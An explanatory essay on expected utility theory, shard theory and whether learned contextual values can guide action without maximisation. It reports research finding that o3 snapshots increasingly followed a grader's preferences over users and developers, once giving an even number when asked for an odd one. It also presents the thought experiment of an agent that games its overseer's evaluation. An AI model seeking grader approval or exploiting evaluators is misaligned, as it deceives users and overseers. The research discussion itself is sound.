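# Caring Without Maximising Expected Utility: How Learned Values Could Guide Action

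## What does it mean to maximise expected utility over all plans, and what could replace it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns a number to each possible outcome of its actions, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest weighted average. Economists and philosophers developed the theory as a standard for human choices. Many writers on advanced artificial intelligence then adopted it to describe a very capable machine, which they pictured searching the space of possible plans and carrying out the one with the highest score. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), raised a question he expected from doubters: what else could a smart agent be doing, if not optimising an expected utility function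 over all possible plans? He answers that many learned influences, each active in some situations, can shape which plans an agent thinks of and which it accepts.

### The rule and what it would cost to follow

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that an agent can consider before acting, such as "drive to the airport" or "drive unless it snows, and then take the train". The agent's world model predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. Its utility function, U, scores each outcome by how much the agent favours it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a delivery drone to show why both parts matter. The drone's goal determines whether it carries pizzas or bombs, but a drone whose only goal is to deliver someone's dinner is still dangerous if its map places the customer's house on a highway, because it will land among moving cars.

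The expected utility of a plan p is

EU(p) = Σ P(outcome | p) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and P(outcome | p) is the probability of an outcome if the agent carries out p. The rule is to choose the p with the highest EU. Suppose plan A leads for certain to an outcome with utility 5, while plan B has a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 12 and otherwise yields 0. Then EU(A) = 5 and EU(B) = 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, so the agent takes B. These are units of utility and not of money. Someone whose utility equals the square root of her winnings in pounds, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before, would compare about 2.24 for a sure £5 with about 1.73 for an even chance of £12. She would keep the £5, and she would be maximising expected utility all the same.

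Much of the debate borrows its other terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number computed by the training procedure. The agent's policy is the mapping from its situation, including its internal state, to its action. Every agent has a policy, even one that never considers a plan. In reinforcement, the training algorithm responds to reward by changing the agent so that the computations behind its recent behaviour become more likely to recur. Designers usually want the policy with the highest expected total reward, so the training specification includes a sum much like expected utility, which the algorithm uses as a measure for adjusting the agent. Much of the disagreement is about whether the trained agent itself computes or pursues that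 sum.

Taken literally, the rule requires the agent to score every plan. Ten available actions at each of 20 steps give 10^20 fixed sequences, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them a second would need a little over 3,000 years. There are far more plans if the agent can choose each action based on what it has observed so far. With two possible observations after each step, a complete plan has to specify an action for each of about a million decision points, and the number of such plans has over a million digits. Some problems have exact shortcuts. A route planner can find the shortest road without listing every route, because the best way onward from a junction does not depend on how the driver got there. Such shortcuts need a manageable number of distinct situations. A board puzzle or a road map may have few enough, but a career or a research programme has too many.

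No physical agent, then, follows the rule over all the plans open to it in the real world. A defender of the maximising view can accept this but argue that capable agents approximate the rule, and do so more closely as their computing power grows. This reply is reasonable but ambiguous, because it might describe what happens inside the agent or only how the agent's choices look from outside.

### Maximising, and choosing as if one were maximising

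An explicit maximiser internally computes expected utilities and selects the option with the highest. An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described by a utility function, whatever process produces them. For example, two devices might choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, both measured in units of utility. The first multiplies the prize by its probability and gambles if the result is larger than the guaranteed reward. The second uses no probabilities and gambles whenever the prize is more than twice the guaranteed reward. If every gamble has a 50% chance of winning, the devices make the same choices, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching. But if they are offered 5 for certain or a 10% chance of 12, the first compares 5 with 1.2 and takes the 5, while the second still gambles.

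The theorems that people most often cite in favour of the maximising picture are about as-if maximising. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one in 1944, for choices among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the four conditions they placed on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
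- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

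The theorem implies little about how an agent works internally, as we can see from how the utilities are assigned. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's must be 3/4. The theorist infers this number from preferences that the traveller could have without ever consulting it.

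Savage (1972, first published 1954) extended the result in *Foundations of Statistics* to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, which here is the egg being good or rotten. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. He wanted preferences to be determined, at least in principle, by decisions between acts rather than by answers to introspective questions, so his theory deliberately leaves out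 the process that leads to a decision.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, therefore describes both results in terms of agents who choose "as though" they were maximising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula may match its psychology better. But they also note that the best explanation of such orderly preferences may well be that the agent really has those beliefs and desires. That inference seems strong for an agent that satisfies the axioms across a wide range of unfamiliar choices, but weak for one observed in only a few familiar ones, like the device with the rule about doubling.

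Philosophers also disagree about how strongly the theorems support expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats them as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that they cannot serve as foundations for decision theory at all, either as a description of how people choose or as a norm for how they should. Even on the more favourable view, the theorems support a conclusion about which preferences are rational, not about how a brain or a network arrives at a choice.

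### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Any agent counts as an as-if maximiser of expected utility unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. For any policy, we can treat the entire history of what the agent observed and did as the outcome, then assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent always acted as the policy prescribes and 0 to every other. The policy then has the highest possible expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation, which others had made before him, to argue that coherent preferences do not imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with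 coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Whether inconsistent preferences would harm an agent, and whether it would change as a result, is a separate question about its environment and training.

Redescribing outcomes can also reconcile the theory with choices that look like plain violations of it. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Yet many also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets and nothing on the rest to $2,400 on 34 tickets and nothing on the rest. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function over sums of money can satisfy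 both. But the contradiction disappears if "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that if such redescription is always available, the theory becomes "effectively vacuous or impotent as a standard of rationality".

The remedy is to specify in advance what the utility function may depend on, such as money or the number of diamonds in existence. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can then turn out false, and it predicts unobserved choices. The maximising picture and its rivals can therefore differ in substance about both the mechanism, meaning what the agent computes on the way to a decision, and behaviour in new situations. Mechanisms that led to the same choices in old situations can lead to different choices in new ones, as the two gambling devices did at odds of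 one in ten.

### Small worlds

Savage did not believe that anyone could apply his theory to a whole life. The theory treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan. A cook who fears that an egg is rotten, for example, chooses at the outset among acts such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its logical extreme, he wrote, it would require a person to envisage every conceivable policy for the rest of her life, in the most minute detail, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, let alone a lifetime.

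Savage therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", problems that the decision-maker has artificially simplified until it is feasible to plan for every contingency in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one in which some contingencies cannot be dealt with before they arise. Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing the small world, and he suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience that no complete set of general principles can capture.

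This admission matters for Turner's question because expected utility ranks the options only once a small world is in place. Something else has to determine which options and distinctions go into it. An explicit maximiser could try to calculate which plans are worth thinking about, but that calculation has options of its own, so at some point the agent has to rely on a disposition it did not choose by calculating. Every real agent therefore has some dispositions of this kind. The remaining dispute is over how much of the agent's competence, and how much of what it cares about, lies in them.

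Binmore gives a further reason for Savage's restriction of his theory to small worlds. Savage's axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another, but people do not start with consistent judgements. They reach them by working out what their gut feelings imply in various possible futures and revising those that conflict. Savage himself revised his first answers to Allais's problem when he learned that they were inconsistent. A person can complete this work in advance only in a small world. Binmore accepts expected utility as a modelling tool but objects to treating it as the only rational way to decide everywhere. If he is right, preferences that fit a utility function at least sometimes result from reflection that the theory leaves out.

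### Caring, and three separate claims

If an agent can act well without maximising, we need a definition of caring that doesn't depend on having a utility function. A working definition is that an agent cares about something when its decisions reliably depend on how it represents that thing. A father cares about his daughter's safety if, in a wide range of situations, what he does changes with what he believes about her. He hurries when he thinks she is near the road and rearranges his afternoon when he hears that her school is closing early. If he falsely believes she is in danger, he still runs, because his decision depends on his representation of her. Both an explicit maximiser and an agent with no overall score can care in this sense. The definition does not require feeling, and it allows for degrees of caring. Levine observes that agency also comes in degrees, from a thermostat that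 pursues a temperature to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead. A thermostat barely meets the definition, because it tracks one quantity and has one response to it.

Applying the definition takes some judgement, because someone has to decide which state of a brain or network represents the daughter. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the same problem more generally. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes of a system's internal states depend on how the researcher interprets them. Experiments that alter a candidate state and check whether behaviour changes to match leave less room for arbitrary interpretation, but they still leave some.

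The case for agents that care without maximising expected utility involves three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The first is possibility, that an agent could pursue its ends competently over long periods without scoring every plan or aiming at the highest score. The second is actuality, that human brains or some existing AI systems work this way. The third is stability, that such an agent would keep working this way as it grew more capable and began to examine and revise how it decides. One well-understood example would establish possibility, but finding out how a particular language model makes its choices requires studying that model. Even excellent evidence about present brains and networks cannot settle stability, because greater capability may change how an agent decides.

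## How can many learned, situation-triggered values add up to purposeful action?

Shard theory is a proposal about how people, and perhaps artificial agents, acquire values and act on them. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as influences on decision-making that were formed by past rewards and are activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and "contextual value" is a plainer name for it. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described the theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

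Particular situations also trigger reflexes, but reflexes alone couldn't get a person through medical school. The theory therefore has to explain how many situation-triggered values could together produce an agent that plans ahead and sticks to its plans.

### From a taste of juice to a value

The account starts from the assumptions that the cortex begins life with more or less random connections, learns by predicting its own sensory input, and learns from reward. In learning by prediction (self-supervised learning), the brain might guess what is at the edge of the visual field, then look and correct the guess. Learning by prediction builds the world model, while reward builds the values.

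A baby flailing about might happen to get some juice in his mouth. The sugar on his tongue activates reward circuitry that he was born with. Credit assignment is the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens. It has to be crude, because the reward circuitry can't recognise a juice pouch or work out how the baby got it. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview of the research programme, suggests a rule simple enough for the evolutionarily older parts of the brain: strengthen every computation that ran during the last 30 seconds, except those that were already running just before. This rule strengthens the computation that made the baby reach for the pouch in front of him, along with one that happened to make him kick at the time. But only reaching keeps leading to juice, so only reaching becomes well established over many rewards.

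At this stage the baby has something close to a reflex to reach for a pouch when he sees one. Further rewards extend it. If he cries and an adult brings a pouch, he can reach for it, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Turning round to look for the pouch and predicting where it might be also lead to juice, so they are strengthened too. By then the influence on his actions depends on the concept of juice in his world model rather than on a patch of colour in front of him, and he can crawl towards a pouch he cannot see.

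The influence also comes to act on a general-purpose planner, which works out how to reach any kind of goal. Pope and Turner describe this as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for the way an active shard makes the planner more likely to take up some thoughts, subgoals and plans, and less likely to take up others. The shard does not normally do any planning itself. If remembering juice at a certain moment has tended to lead to plans that ended with juice, reward has strengthened the tendency to remember it at such moments. If the baby has never thought of the pouch at such a moment, the theory gives no reason to expect that thought more than any other random one.

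CHAI's example shows how the same steps could produce a value unrelated to food. Seeing a friend smile activates the reward centre in a person's brain. Credit assignment then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a contextual influence towards friendship. According to the theory, innate drives determine that a smile is rewarding in the first place.

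### Reward as the cause of a value and not its object

The baby in this story ends up wanting juice, not reward. Textbooks on reinforcement learning, by contrast, commonly say that the agent's job is to maximise reward. Turner argued in 2022 that reward is "not the optimization target". He predicted that trained agents generally would not come to value their reward signal above all else. He also argued that, unlike a utility function, reward does not express how good an outcome is. Reward changes the agent much as a chisel changes a block of stone, and the values the agent ends up with need not resemble the reward.

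In one of Udell's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations then running, which were about recognising, grasping and carrying rubbish. Later the robot's world model includes the button, so the robot could press it and reward itself. But its decisions still come from computations about rubbish, and it leaves the button alone because it can predict that a few presses would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. He makes the same point about heroin. Many people know how strongly the drug acts on the brain's reward circuitry, and they avoid it because they foresee that their other values would suffer.

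One objection is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so it should favour agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training game is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answers that an agent that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favour agents that choose this way. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, points out that a feature such as redness is less likely to track reward perfectly as the range of training tasks widens.

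*Physics of RL* turns this concern into a toy mathematical model. An AI system can tackle each training task either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using a skill specific to the task, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Reasoning about reward comes to dominate, even if it was rare at first, if it performs better at the start, improvements in it carry over to other tasks at least as well as improvements in the specific skills do, and the tasks are varied enough. The model assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by researchers from four organisations, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training set-ups.

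The type of learning algorithm matters too. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later specified that he had been discussing policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. These methods directly adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely. In 2025 he conceded a larger point that he had not understood in 2022. A language model learns from a vast amount of human text before any reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have thoughts about reward, and training may well strengthen them.

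Evidence that this happens came the following year. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the system that awards the reward, prefers a certain style of code, while the user or the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measured how far the model followed the grader. This difference tended to grow from the early snapshots to the late ones, while comparisons between two authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The late snapshot's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a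 separate example, a late snapshot answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Still, the o3 result counts against Turner's prediction, at least for some language models after extensive reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else. The result also fits Turner's account of what reward does. If a model already has thoughts about its grader and they lead to reward, reward will strengthen them, just as it strengthened the robot's thoughts about rubbish.

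### Values as parts of a policy

Turner also gives the idea a more formal shape. Let C be the set of mental contexts that bear on a decision, each made up of what the agent perceives, how hungry it is, what it remembers and what it is halfway through planning. Let A be the set of actions, including mental ones such as setting a subgoal. The agent's policy is then a function

π: C → A

that maps each mental context to an action. In a person the brain implements this function, and in an artificial agent the network does. A contextual value is a subcircuit of the policy, a part that affects the output in some contexts and has little or no effect in others.

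Turner's example is a person who values candy. His brain contains rules such as these:

- If he recognises candy at the centre of his visual field, he grabs it.
- If his hunger is above 50, his sugar level is below 6 and the plan he is forming would make candy obtainable, his planner receives the subgoal of getting candy.
- If he hears the word "candy" and his hunger is above 20, he salivates.

The numbers are arbitrary. Turner imagines that tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime create a few thousand such rules. The rule about the planner is the only one of the three that an animal unable to plan couldn't have, and it matters most for purposeful action because it lets passing hunger start a chain of reasoning about shops, money and bus routes.

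No single rule is essential. The person would still value candy if he lost the rule about salivating, or if that rule started to apply at a hunger of 14. But if we replaced the concept of candy with that of flowers in every rule, he would eat flowers when hungry. And if the rules applied in very few situations, or in situations he never met, candy would rarely affect what he does. This fits the working definition of caring as decisions that reliably depend on how the agent represents a thing, and it explains how caring can come in degrees. Two people can also care about the same thing differently. Of two pupils who value doing well at school, one may practise test-taking tricks while the other forgets a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book, and both will probably learn a lot.

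Turner concludes that "maximise my candy value" is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. Maximising requires something that ranks the options, usually by giving each a number. The candy value outputs actions, such as grabbing, salivating or setting a subgoal, and these need not have any ranking. We could choose a number to maximise, such as the firing rate of the neurons through which the candy circuit acts, but the situation that made them fire fastest would probably involve some freakish stimulus rather than a life full of candy.

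This argument shows only that a value does not have to be a score, and that a person can value candy without having a quantity anywhere in his head that we could safely maximise. Some contextual values may still score plans. Someone who values candy can use his world model to predict how much candy each of two plans would bring, and choose the plan with more. Turner's sketch of a planning agent that values diamonds works this way. Its "diamond shard" evaluates the predicted consequences of a plan, and the agent adopts a change to the plan if the evaluation goes up.

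### A boy walks away from his friends

Turner's most detailed illustration of how these parts could work together is a thought experiment about a schoolboy he calls "value-child". The boy has been neglecting his schoolwork, and his mother has somehow given him two new values, working hard and behaving well. (Turner thinks it would go badly wrong if she instead made him care about whether she would rate his plans as hard-working.) On his first day with the new values, the boy sees his friends at school. His perceptual system recognises them, and his existing value for friendship makes him wave. They come over and start talking about the video game Fortnite.

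His world model now predicts that the conversation will stay on Fortnite, which will activate his value for games more and more strongly. Thoughts about games are rewarding, so they will lead to more of the same, and he will still be daydreaming when Mr Buck's maths class begins. The world model's old prediction that he will pay only token attention in class dates from before he cared about his work, so the model replaces it with one in which he tries to concentrate. Even in the new prediction, the daydreaming reduces how much he learns.

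The value for working hard is sensitive to this quantity. The unwelcome prediction triggers a learned query to his world model, which identifies the cause as standing next to friends who are talking about Fortnite. The two new values then make him less likely to choose to stay with his friends, and they activate the planner. The planner adopts the subgoal of removing the cause of the distraction, and then the more concrete subgoal of getting away from his friends. The boy is not aware of any of this. He feels vaguely uncomfortable and finds himself looking for an excuse to leave. He asks one of the others, Steven, about a maths problem and starts walking away.

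Turner calls the story speculative, and it is not evidence that any child's brain works like this. It shows how an agent could protect a future activity without comparing all its possible plans or aiming for one it would rate highly. Much of the intelligence in the story comes from the world model, which traces the distraction to its cause, and the planner, which finds a remedy. The values make the agent sensitive to certain predictions. Because they all act through the same world model and planner, a value that is active only briefly can still have lasting effects, as when someone in a studious mood signs up for a three-year course. But the story assumes a world model that can identify causes and a planner that can generate subgoals, and an account of purposeful action would have to explain those too.

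### A worked example with two situations

The following example shows how the same agent can choose differently in different situations, and what it gains by foreseeing this. Suppose a pupil thinks of three plans for the morning and predicts how much learning and play each would bring. In class, her values give learning a weight of 0.8 and play a weight of 0.3. Among friends, they give learning a weight of 0.3 and play a weight of 0.9. Multiplying each predicted amount by its weight and adding the results gives the following totals.

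| Plan | Learning | Play | Total in class | Total among friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Mix of both | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Game | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

She studies in class and plays the game among friends. Suppose she is in the classroom with a free hour before the next lesson, and can either stay or join her friends. If her world model covers only the hour ahead, and not how her own priorities will shift, she may join them and expect to study anyway. If it predicts the shift, she can see that joining them will lead to the game, which is worth 1.5 by her currently active weights, and that staying will lead to studying, which is worth 4.0, so she stays. If she had faced the choice when she was already among friends, she would have compared 4.5 for the game with 1.5 for studying and stayed with them. The values active at the moment of choice can therefore determine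 which values will be active later.

Udell describes a similar case involving a career choice. Someone has an offer from a leading law school but dislikes a selfish streak in himself and expects life as a corporate lawyer to strengthen it. Although the money would have served his other aims, he turns the offer down while his other values still outweigh his selfishness.

The weighted sum is only an illustration. The theory does not specify that values produce numbers or that they combine by addition. Engineers can build something of this general form. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the context determines how strongly each of ten basic human values, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, is activated, and the agent's action depends on both the context and these activations. The designers chose this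 structure, so their work does not show that training on reward would produce it.

Situation-triggered values can also leave the pupil with less of both things she values. If she spends half her mornings in class and half among friends, she averages 2.5 units each of learning and play. Choosing the mix every time would give her 3 of each, but neither situation leads her to choose it. Udell expects capable shards to arrive at such common policies through something like negotiation. On his reading, a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar has values that negotiate badly. With perfect negotiation, he writes, the agent would come to behave much like one maximising a blended utility function. He regards shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent with limited computing power, not as an alternative to one.

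### Which parts of the theory are essential

In December 2022 Chan divided shard theory into nine theses and gave his opinion of each. One thesis can be false without the others being false, and only some of them bear on whether an agent can care about things without maximising expected utility.

| Thesis | Needed for | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well described as made up of shards | Possibility | Wants more detailed models of agents, but doubts that shards are the right unit |
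| 2. Shards mostly concern things in the world model, not sensations or reward | Possibility | Agrees that capable agents have world models |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reward has shaped | Possibility | Accepts that reward shapes an agent's internals, but finds no account of how bids combine |
| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent pursues | The account of where values come from | Agrees in part, but expects advanced AI to show behaviour like reward hacking |
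| 5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will take control | Predicting whether the agent stays as it is | Expects agents to become more coherent, perhaps by shards merging |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the course of training and little on the network's architecture | Neither | Accepts some dependence on training and is unsure about architecture |
| 7. Trainers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards | Neither | Thinks it possible in principle and hard in practice |
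| 8. Goals that diverge from the reward are not a separate problem for alignment | Neither | Sympathetic, but finds the usual division of the problem useful |
| 9. The theory describes human values well | Actuality, in people | Leaves it to specialists, and finds that it fits his own experience poorly |

The possibility claim rests on the first three theses. Without the fourth, an agent could still have contextual values, but some might come from evolution or a programmer, or the grader's approval might be one of them. The sixth and seventh matter to people who hope to train safe AI systems, and Chan's evidence on them is discouraging. When researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, the networks represented numbers as combinations of waves. Networks with one architecture used three to five main frequencies, while those with another used up to 50, and the frequencies also varied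 with the random starting point. If a trainer can't predict how a network will learn to add, predicting its values would probably be even harder.

Chan's most important criticism is that the essential theses are underspecified. He found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a network. As far as he could tell, the theory does not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works or how the bids combine into an action. These details would explain how many influences add up to one course of action, but the value-child story only stipulates them, and only for a single morning.

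### Disputes over originality and testing

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote that most of the theory's claims are at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones are original. He pointed to earlier models of the mind as a collection of agents and to work on active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing errors in the brain's predictions. He thought the new claims were mostly confused, including the claim that the genome cannot specify human values. He also complained that the new vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find existing work, though he credited the theory with bringing these ideas to a wider audience in the field.

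In one of the earlier models, published by Kaj Sotala, subagents send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which picks a winner based partly on reinforcement learning and on how well each subagent has predicted in the past. Chan had argued that shard theory differs from subagent models because shards do not plan for themselves. Sotala replied that his model already included "habitual" subagents, which mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. Chan conceded that the two had a lot in common and that he should have reviewed Sotala's work, but he found it odd to call something an agent if it pursues no goal.

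Turner met a similar complaint about his argument on reward. Researchers who in 2019 had analysed how training can produce an agent with goals of its own told him their work already contained the point. Another commenter objected that fewer people had been making the mistake than Turner supposed. Turner replied that he had considered this, but thought it unlikely that most alignment researchers already understood the point, because they kept making statements that suggested otherwise. None of this affects whether the claims are true. But if Kulveit is right, much of the relevant evidence is in neuroscience and psychology papers that never use the word "shard".

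A more serious question is whether any evidence could refute the theory. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, its proponents replied that the best way to attack the theory is through its assumptions. If the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had equipped it with specialised modules for most of what people value, the theory would fail as an account of human values. They conceded that the theory as a whole is hard to test by experiment. A person's shards depend on their history of rewards, and different histories can produce a very wide range of values, so the theory rules out few values in advance. Turner has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

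The o3 experiment illustrates the problem. A shard theorist can explain a model that ignores its grader by saying that reward strengthened other thoughts, and a model that follows its grader by saying that reward strengthened thoughts about the grader. Only a prediction made before training about which would happen could test the theory.

Its proponents reply that the theory does restrict which situations should trigger a value. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Under shard theory, they obeyed because rewards had strengthened deference in similar situations. If people became especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would be evidence against the theory, but it would also be evidence against most other theories of behaviour, so this is a weak test. Udell points out that shard theory has more trouble explaining why older people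 often learn from mistakes they made long before, with no new reward or punishment to prompt them. The brain's simple reward circuitry should have no access to their improved understanding. He had no good explanation, and wrote that such puzzles might well falsify the theory.

A more precise test requires knowing the learner's history of rewards, and nobody has such a record for a person. With an artificial network, researchers can log every reward, then examine and alter the resulting circuits. Chan therefore suggested looking for shards in small game-playing agents, and Turner and others later studied a network trained to solve mazes.

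## Is steering a search different from maximising a score?

In 2022 Turner, writing with Garrett Baker, imagined a counterpart to the schoolboy who walked away from his friends. In this version, the mother gives her son an overwhelming wish to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls this boy "evaluation-child". While value-child wants to work hard, evaluation-child wants plans that his mother would rate highly, so he uses a mental model of her to score each plan and picks the one with the highest score.

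At first the two boys behave alike, because the mother is smarter than her son and mostly rates his plans accurately. They diverge as evaluation-child becomes more intelligent. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Evaluation-child therefore works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Later he works out her evaluation procedure in detail and discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees to the left makes his model of her return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. This is now the highest-rated plan he knows. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because they would not get any work done.

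### Using an evaluation and aiming at one

Turner calls any procedure that evaluates plans a "grader". A grader-optimiser is an agent that aims to find the plans a grader rates highest. A value-executor is motivated directly by what it values. It may use evaluations, but it does not aim for high ratings.

Suppose a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He uses an evaluation to choose, but he wants a good day out. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Now suppose he comes across a plan for a dull day that tricks anyone who considers it into rating it as wonderful. A grader-optimiser would choose this plan for its rating, but a man who wants fun would avoid it if he understood the trick.

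The grader does not have to exist. An agent could aim at the rating that Albert Einstein would have given its plans, so the argument is not about agents that tamper with a physical device. It is also not about graders used in training, since a robot rewarded for touching diamonds may come to want diamonds rather than good grades.

Turner's main targets were proposals for AI systems motivated by an overseer's approval, or by the verdict of some idealised group of people. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent. Simpler goals did not seem to make the problem easier, which he took as a warning sign. A very intelligent agent free to consider any plan in the real world could exploit a grader for planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses,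 as well as one for human values. Turner admitted that he had no precise definition of his distinction and relied on examples to convey it.

### The optimizer's curse

Evaluation-child exploits errors on purpose, but anyone who picks the highest-rated of several plans runs into a milder version of the problem, called the optimizer's curse. The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). They considered a decision-maker whose estimates are unbiased, meaning that her estimate for any given option is right on average. Even so, her estimate for the option she chooses will tend to be too high.

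The proof takes one line, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out. Let μ stand for a plan's true value and V for its estimated value. Call the chosen plan, which has the highest estimate, c, and the plan that is truly best b. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right side is the error in the estimate for one fixed plan, so it averages zero. The left side is the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of its estimate, and its average therefore can't be below zero.

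To see how large the disappointment can be, suppose that n plans are each worth 0 and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then the largest of n random draws. It is below a number v only if all n draws are, which has probability F(v)^n, where F(v) is the probability that a single draw is below v. For three plans, the average winning estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. There is no exact formula for large n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several good approximations, which give the later figures in this table.

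| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1 million | 4.86 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 |

The curse grows slowly with the number of plans. The average overestimate never exceeds √(2 ln n) for n plans, and going from a million plans to ten billion adds only about 1.6 to it.

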